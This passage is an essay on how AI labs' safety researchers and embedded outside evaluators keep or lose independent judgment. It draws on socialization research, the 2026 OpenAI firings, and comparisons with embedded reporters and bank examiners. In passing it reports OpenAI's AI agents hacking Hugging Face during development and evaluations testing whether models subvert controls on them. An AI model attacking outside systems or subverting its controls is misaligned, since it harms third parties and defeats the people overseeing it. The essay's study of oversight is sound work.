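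Staff at two labs have also opposed particular uses of their models. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes how hundreds of them urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. They disputed what their employers should sell and to whom, but did not address whether their employers should build more capable models.

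So the premise is too broad. More likely, capabilities colleagues consider it settled that their own lab should keep building until everyone slows down together, which is only one part of the strategy. A newcomer who learned from them could come to sincerely support regulation and still think, perhaps rightly, that it is naive to ask her lab to stop alone.

### Outside ties after the October firings

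The remaining premise is that nothing outside the team offsets its influence. Former fellows may have friends at other labs, and academics like Ruth have their former departments. Some safety researchers' jobs also involve working with outside evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers from its safety and alignment teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute partly about such ties.

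NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports what three fired employees wrote about their dismissals. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, while they investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that she was fired over her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

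OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their mishandling of it went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers feared the dismissals, and what the company had said about them, had weakened a culture of open disagreement.

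Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. If OpenAI told a newcomer exactly what the three had done wrong, she could avoid doing the same and keep talking to METR. But if she hears only that people who talked to METR lost their jobs, she can't tell which conversation went too far, and the cautious response is to talk to METR less. Even a justified dismissal could therefore weaken ties to outside groups.

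The three worked on safety and alignment teams, and their ties outside the lab were strong enough to become the subject of a dispute with it, so the case doesn't show that embedding was responsible. It does suggest that an employer can make outside ties riskier for everyone at once, whichever team they work on.

### What a comparison would need

Even if all four premises held, separation might not do better, although OpenAI's history seems at first to suggest that it does. Leike, who headed a separate team there, challenged the lab's strategy. He wrote that he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities" for some time before he resigned, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

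But the head of a well-known team makes news when he quits, while few people notice when a junior researcher leaves a training team after a quarrel with her manager. Leike was also a senior researcher with views of his own before OpenAI gave him the team. Separate teams may make people more willing to challenge strategy, or people already inclined to do so may end up leading them.

Comparing how often people objected before and after each of OpenAI's many restructurings would not isolate the effect of structure, because the people changed too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company had had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 remained by that August. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". If those who left were the most critical, objections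 would have become rarer even if embedding had no effect on anyone who stayed.

Departures from OpenAI continued in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people from safety, ethics or alignment who left within a few weeks that summer, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group. A newcomer who arrived in September would have had fewer senior people who could show her how to dissent, whichever team she joined.

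A lab could learn more from its next reorganization by planning a study before it happens. An outside researcher could ask safety staff in confidence about their doubts and whom they go to for advice, before the move and again six months later. The researcher could then compare those whose desks moved with those whose desks didn't. The groups would be small, and managers might have moved people for reasons related to their opinions, but the results would still be better evidence than resignation letters.

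### The onboarding tactics give no single answer

Van Maanen and Schein's tactics do not clearly predict whether an embedded safety hire will challenge her lab. She usually joins a team alone and learns by doing the work, so her onboarding is individual and informal, which Jones associated with innovation. But she also learns from experienced colleagues, which makes her onboarding serial, the tactic he found most strongly linked to acceptance.

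It is debatable whether Ruth's entry is serial, because the engineers don't do her kind of job. They can show her how the team works, but if she is its first safety researcher, none of them has held her post. Her entry is then serial for the team but disjunctive for the safety role. She might become quite conventional about how the team trains models and inventive about what its safety researcher does.

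A new safety researcher placed in a separate safety team would probably still join alone and learn on the job, and she would have experienced colleagues to copy.

| Pair | Embedded hire | Hire in a separate safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Usually individual | Usually individual |
| Formal or informal | Informal | Informal |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial for the team, and often disjunctive for the safety role | Serial for both |
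| Sequential, fixed, investiture | Depends on the manager | Depends on the manager |

The two columns are nearly the same. The only clear difference is in the third row, where the separate team looks slightly more likely to produce custodians. This coding doesn't support the idea that separation keeps people independent.

The two cases differ in the opinions of the people the newcomer learns from. A separate team may have a tradition of criticizing the lab, and the lab may badly need a custodian, someone who accepts that tradition as she finds it. She is also likely to share her teachers' blind spots. If everyone on the team worries about deception and nobody thinks about theft of the model, she may not think about theft either.

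The "us-versus-them" problem can also arise in a separate safety team, whose members may agree so thoroughly about the engineers' faults that criticizing them takes no independence. Ruth would find it hard to tell such a team that a model is safe, whereas inside a capabilities team she would find it hard to say that the model should not be released.

### Reporters who traveled with the troops

Coverage of the 2003 invasion of Iraq provides a measured comparison between people who worked inside a group and people who observed it from elsewhere. The US military let several hundred reporters live and travel with its units, while other reporters covered the war independently or from Baghdad.

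*Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau et al., 2004) compared newspaper stories by embedded and non-embedded reporters. The embedded reporters wrote more favorably about the military in general and about individual troops. Their stories were also more episodic, focusing on particular events and people and giving less of the wider context.

In *Among the Troops*, Lindner (2009) analyzed 742 articles by 156 print journalists from the first six weeks of the Iraq War. Embedded reporters wrote mostly about soldiers and relied heavily on them as sources, while reporters in Baghdad paid much more attention to Iraqi civilians.

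These differences could have arisen without embedded reporters changing their opinions. Someone riding in an armored vehicle sees soldiers all day and can't easily interview a family across the city. Editors and the military also influenced who went where, so the groups may have differed from the start. If the reporters did like the troops more, it may have been because the troops protected them or because they had seen the troops behave well. The studies compared what reporters wrote, so they can't separate these explanations.

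The finding about episodic stories probably carries over best, because it depends on what a person sees and not on sharing danger. An embedded safety researcher sees one model in great detail. Without anyone changing her views, she may write excellent reports about its flaws but seldom write about whether the lab should be building such models, because that question never comes up in her day.

It is less clear that Ruth would adopt the reporters' warmer tone. Her colleagues don't protect her from gunfire, so she lacks that reason for loyalty. But the reporters stayed for weeks and worked for newspapers with editors elsewhere, while Ruth may stay for years and the company she writes about also pays her. In that respect, an embedded reporter is more like a resident assessor, an outside evaluator with employee-like access, than an embedded employee.

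Newspaper editors could also print an embedded reporter's dispatch from a tank column beside another reporter's dispatch from a hospital in Baghdad, so readers could see what each had left out. A lab that moved all its safety researchers into model teams would lose this kind of comparison, because all their reports would come from inside those teams.

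## Arrangements meant to protect independent judgment

Reporters embedded with the army in Iraq worked for their editors and not for the army, which is partly why editors could compare their dispatches. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting evaluators who similarly did not work for the labs.

### Assessors who work for someone else

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had a team of six inside Anthropic since October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, so it shows the evidence to outsiders, who share their conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

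If Marta worked for METR, she might still sit ten feet from Daniel and pick up his habits. But METR would decide on her raise, and she could check her reactions with METR colleagues. A resident post therefore changes who rewards a newcomer and whom else she can ask, but has much less effect on what she sees each day.

That daily view is the main reason to embed assessors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught incidents like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders can also learn little from a finished model about how well a company monitors its own use of it.

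The terms vary a good deal. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's staff can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a narrower project at OpenAI to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, and warns that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's.

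| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Veto over findings | None | None announced | None, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
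| Redactions | Anthropic decides what falls into preset categories | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request them for non-public information |

Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

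As a side effect, these limits partly shield an assessor from the lab's influence, since she can't absorb much of its outlook from people she may not talk to. They also keep her from learning what Daniel could tell her in an afternoon, such as which test everyone on his team privately distrusts.

Goodfire has a different role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An organization that helps debug a model is badly placed to judge it, even if its work is excellent.

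An assessor can depend on a lab even if the lab doesn't pay it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides on each request for more access, and intends to host a larger assessment in early 2027. Anyone who wants the larger assessment to happen has a reason to be agreeable during the smaller one. As a safeguard, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the findings without redactions.

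Some of the best evidence that it matters who selects and pays auditors comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck a share of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

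The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A chimney reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about a model. Even so, the experiment suggests that having an outside employer isn't enough to protect an assessor's independence if the lab still picks the assessor. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to suggest by mid-December 2026 what governments might do for embedded evaluators, including how to pay for them.

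### METR's reports from inside Anthropic

METR's recent reviews show how deeper access can affect publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

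In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this time after seeing extensive private data. Anthropic no longer had a veto. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

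This is roughly what one should expect, because an assessor who sees more secrets has more to leave out, but it still limits what the arrangement can achieve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. A reader of the redacted assessment relies on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but still can't check the reasoning.

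METR also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which would mean the company had missed the crossing. The review came three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, and it is too early to know whether METR's assessors will be as willing to disagree after two years of regular contact with Anthropic's staff.

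The disagreement was about whether Anthropic had reached a threshold it had set for itself, not whether it should be building such models. OpenAI's assessors have similarly narrow briefs. Resident assessors may therefore catch broken promises and bad tests but do little to challenge a lab's strategy, unless their home organizations do so separately.

### What happened to the bank examiners

Anthropic compares its resident assessors to bank examiners, government supervisors who work inside the large banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison flatters the lab because examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from Constellation, a research center that hosts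 some lab staff.

Gyges goes further and says that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against that. Being able to disagree publicly also gives METR an advantage over a bank examiner, whose findings about a particular bank usually stay confidential. But the argument about authority is sound, and even bank supervisors who had authority have a discouraging record.

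After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described excessive deference to banks and employees who were afraid to speak up. One supervisor told him of seeing "capture", the process by which regulators come to serve the firms they regulate, set in within three weeks on the job. The Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015), the record of a November 2014 hearing, includes another supervisor's explanation that when a bank is earning four or five billion dollars a quarter, it is "very hard to challenge". Staff at a fast-growing AI lab may face the same difficulty.

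Beim's interviews took place just after a disaster, when everyone knew which warnings had mattered, so he may have heard more about deference than he would have in 2006. Still, his findings are close to what socialization research would predict. Examiners spent their days with bankers who knew more about the bank than they did, and adopted some of the bankers' sense of what was normal.

The hearing followed a different kind of complaint, from Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had assigned to Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded her colleagues before the New York Fed fired her in 2012, after seven months. One senator said the recordings showed that her superiors wanted her findings softened because they feared disappointing the bank. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. If she was right, the pressure came from her own employer, so an outside employer protects an assessor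 only if people there can disagree with one another. Marta's safety at METR would depend on METR's managers as well as Anthropic's.

William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, told the senators that examiners had to move to another institution after three to five years. Rotation interrupts friendships and gives examiners less reason to please a particular bank, but it can't do much about early socialization. If capture can set in within three weeks, or if a newcomer can come to resemble the veterans within six months, as the police recruits in Union City did, either can happen well before an examiner has to move.

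The effect of rotation is hard to measure because bank supervisors don't move staff at random. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied a related arrangement in which federal and state supervisors take turns examining certain American banks on a schedule set in advance. This let them compare how the two treated the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient.

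The study compared agencies, so it doesn't show whether an individual examiner becomes more lenient over time. The difference between agencies had more to do with how much weight they gave to the local economy. The study did not find that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The result suggests that a second organization should occasionally examine the same models at a lab, even if the first one seems honest.

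Dudley described another safeguard, in which examiners from many institutions review one issue across several banks. METR could try something similar because it now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each lab would have to let its assessors compare its practices with a competitor's, and it might well refuse.

Rotation is difficult where experts are scarce. If METR kept six people at Anthropic and moved each of them after 18 months, it would need four replacements a year. Each would spend the first weeks learning where things are, relying heavily on the lab's staff for answers.

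### Managers, mentors and the right to leave

Resident assessors don't change the position of the lab's own safety hires, who will always outnumber them. A lab could protect its employees' judgment in several ways, some of which are already partly in place.

| Measure | What it changes for a newcomer | Status at the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Manager outside research | Who rewards her | OpenAI moved the other way in July 2026 |
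| Mentor from another team | Whom she copies | Not known to be in use for this purpose |
| Guaranteed publication | Who judges her work | Assessors can publish, subject to redactions; no known guarantee for employees |
| Fixed-term post with a right of return | What she loses by leaving | Partial: OpenAI residents with academic posts take formal leave |
| Protected channel | What she risks by objecting | A legal requirement in California for the largest developers |
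| Record of early disagreements | What she remembers of her own views | Not known to be in use |
| Assigned critic | Whether anyone argues the other side | Not known to be standard practice |

If Marta reported to a manager outside research, her incentives would change, but she would still work beside the same people. Internal auditors offer a precedent, since they commonly report to a committee of the board rather than to the executives whose accounts they check. OpenAI has given Transluce's staff a comparable route by letting them take a dispute directly to the board's safety committee. The evidence for such reporting lines at labs is mostly reasoning about incentives, and the drawback is that Marta's manager would know less about her daily work.

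The New York Fed tried to change the incentives within existing reporting lines. Dudley said that speaking up had become a factor in examiners' annual reviews. This change is easy to make, and newcomers at least learn from it that someone is supposed to value objections. But the person who rates Marta on speaking up may be the one she challenged. She could also get a top rating by raising only minor issues, such as problems with log files.

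A second mentor from another team would give Marta someone to ask when Daniel deletes a sentence. Experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s suggest that even one ally can make people much less likely to follow a group. Participants said which of three lines matched another after several people working with Asch all gave the same wrong answer, and they followed the group about a third of the time. When one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer, participants went wrong only about a quarter as often. In one version the ally left partway through, and participants kept some of their independence afterward.

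Asch's participants could see the right answer, which Marta often can't, and they had no career at stake. His result is still a reason to give her a second mentor who has little to do with Daniel's team, such as a security engineer who has never worked on a launch. This would take perhaps an hour a week and cause some confusion when the two mentors disagree. The confusion may be useful, because she would learn early on that Daniel's way of doing the job isn't the only one.

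Guaranteed publication would help Ruth, the academic, keep the habit of writing for readers who are independent of her employer. An unconditional guarantee is unrealistic, since some results would help attackers. A lab could instead promise to review a safety paper within sixty days, cut only certain kinds of information and never block the conclusion. METR's experience suggests that under such a promise Ruth could publish a clear warning, but readers might see little of the evidence for it.

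Ruth would lose less by leaving if she had a fixed-term post and a right to return to her old job. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university scientist in the United States can work at a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four, and then go back to her university job. A similar arrangement with a lab would loosen Schein's golden handcuffs, as long as her pay didn't include a lot of stock that she would forfeit by going back. No one appears to have tested whether people on such terms challenge a lab more. They may be left out of long projects, and two years is short for someone who needs six months to understand the tests.

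### Protected channels and what the law covers

A protected channel lets an employee raise a concern without going through her manager, and the company may not punish her for using it. For example, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff a way to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a separate way to report that officer's conduct to members of the board.

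California has made some of these arrangements compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. The act also forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

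The law protects reports that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, which it defines with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. It also protects reports that the developer has broken this law, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The evaluator who fought to keep two weeks of testing when management wanted three days would have a strong claim if the two weeks were in the published framework, and a much weaker one if he had only heard the rule at his induction.

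Marta's belief that the company should stop training larger models doesn't fit easily into either category. She may think the whole industry is heading for disaster without being able to name a specific danger in this model, and the act doesn't protect general disagreement about strategy or a conversation with a reporter. A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 over a similar limit, holding that the supervisory guidance at issue was not the kind of law or regulation the banking whistleblower statute covered.

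The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower rules to reports that a company has broken the act. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a US federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

Whether reporting channels lead to safer decisions is harder to establish. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined records from a large provider of corporate hotlines. Companies whose employees made more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines later. The hotlines may have helped managers fix problems early, or employees at well-run companies may be more likely to trust the hotline.

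A channel for raising concerns affects newcomers' socialization mostly through what they hear about it. Marta learns that the channel exists from a slide on her first day. Daniel's story about the evaluator who now works on billing software gives her an idea of what might happen if she uses it, and she will probably believe him. A lab could respond by telling each new group, with the permission of those involved, about concerns that colleagues had raised and what the company did about them.

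### Writing doubts down before they fade

A newcomer may change her mind without noticing. In a 1973 experiment, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions about busing children to integrate schools, then put them in discussions with a well-prepared student who argued the other side. Many changed their views. When they were asked afterward what they had originally thought, they tended to remember opinions close to their new ones, even though they knew the researchers could check.

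This is a good reason to record a safety hire's disagreements before she starts. Marta could spend half an hour writing down what she thinks the lab gets wrong, how confident she is, and what evidence would change her mind. After six months she would answer the same questions again, then read her first answers. Suppose she first wrote that the lab would never delay a launch over a test result, but no longer believes that. Two launches that the lab did delay would be evidence for her new view, but if she can't say what changed her mind, her doubt may have faded under her colleagues' influence.

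The record might also help Marta hold on to her doubt. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), who repeated Asch's experiment with variations, found that the group swayed people much less if they had written down their own answers first. But people also stick to mistakes they have put in writing. Asking Marta what would change her mind partly addresses this.

Someone the new hire trusts needs to keep the record. If her manager keeps it, she will write something tactful, and the lab could even use it to decide whom not to promote. An outside researcher could hold the answers and tell the lab only how the views of a whole group had changed. With six hires a year, however, almost any summary would identify someone.

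### Appointed critics and real ones

Another common proposal is to appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against a plan whatever she thinks of it. A lab might do this before every launch and give newcomers a turn, so that each has argued against the company at least once in the first few months. Taking a turn would show them that objecting is a normal part of the work, and nobody could blame them for an argument they had been told to make.

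Assigned dissent seems better than none, but sincere dissent appears to work better still. A 1990 meta-analysis by Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they simply took an expert's advice. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared an apparently sincere dissenter with several versions of a role-played devil's advocate. The apparently sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. In a companion experiment, a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further reasons for what they already believed.

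Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found much the same when they gave groups of employees and managers a business decision to make. Groups whose members disagreed from the start looked for more balanced information than groups that agreed. A devil's advocate helped the groups that agreed, but less than real disagreement did.

These were short exercises, and the participants didn't have to work together the next day. The experiments also didn't test what happens when the same person serves as the critic repeatedly. By a lab's fifth launch, colleagues may discount their appointed critic's objections, just as Marta's colleagues may discount those of "our critic".

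A lab would do better to find someone who really doubts the plan and give her time to prepare the case against it. The written record could help find her, if newcomers agreed to let someone ask them about what they wrote. When nobody doubts a launch, an appointed critic is a reasonable substitute, but the lab might also ask why it has hired only people who agree.

### Whether independence costs access and trust

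Executives can reasonably object that these measures are self-defeating, because people say less in front of someone who may publish what they say. To address this, OpenAI's terms with Apollo include a rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule stops Apollo from publishing a misheard remark, but it also lets OpenAI decline to confirm an accurate one, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined.

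METR's history at Anthropic suggests that reviewers can get more access without giving up independence. Its resident team had more access than its earlier reviewers and, unlike them, didn't work under a veto. Anthropic protected itself by redacting instead. Outside pressure probably helped, since both labs made their promises after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public. A lab under less pressure might offer worse terms.

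Trust may also matter less for an assessor than for an employee. The results for temporary newcomers in Kane and Rink's sailboat experiment weakly suggest this, so people may take a METR evaluator's findings seriously even if she remains an outsider.

Ruth has more to lose. If the engineers know that she can publish whatever she hears, they may stop inviting her to the meeting where they choose the training data, where a brief comment from her could fix a problem in an afternoon. She would lose less if the lab gave her a narrower guarantee, letting her publish her conclusions about a model's safety but not what was said in meetings. The engineers could then go on thinking aloud in front of her.
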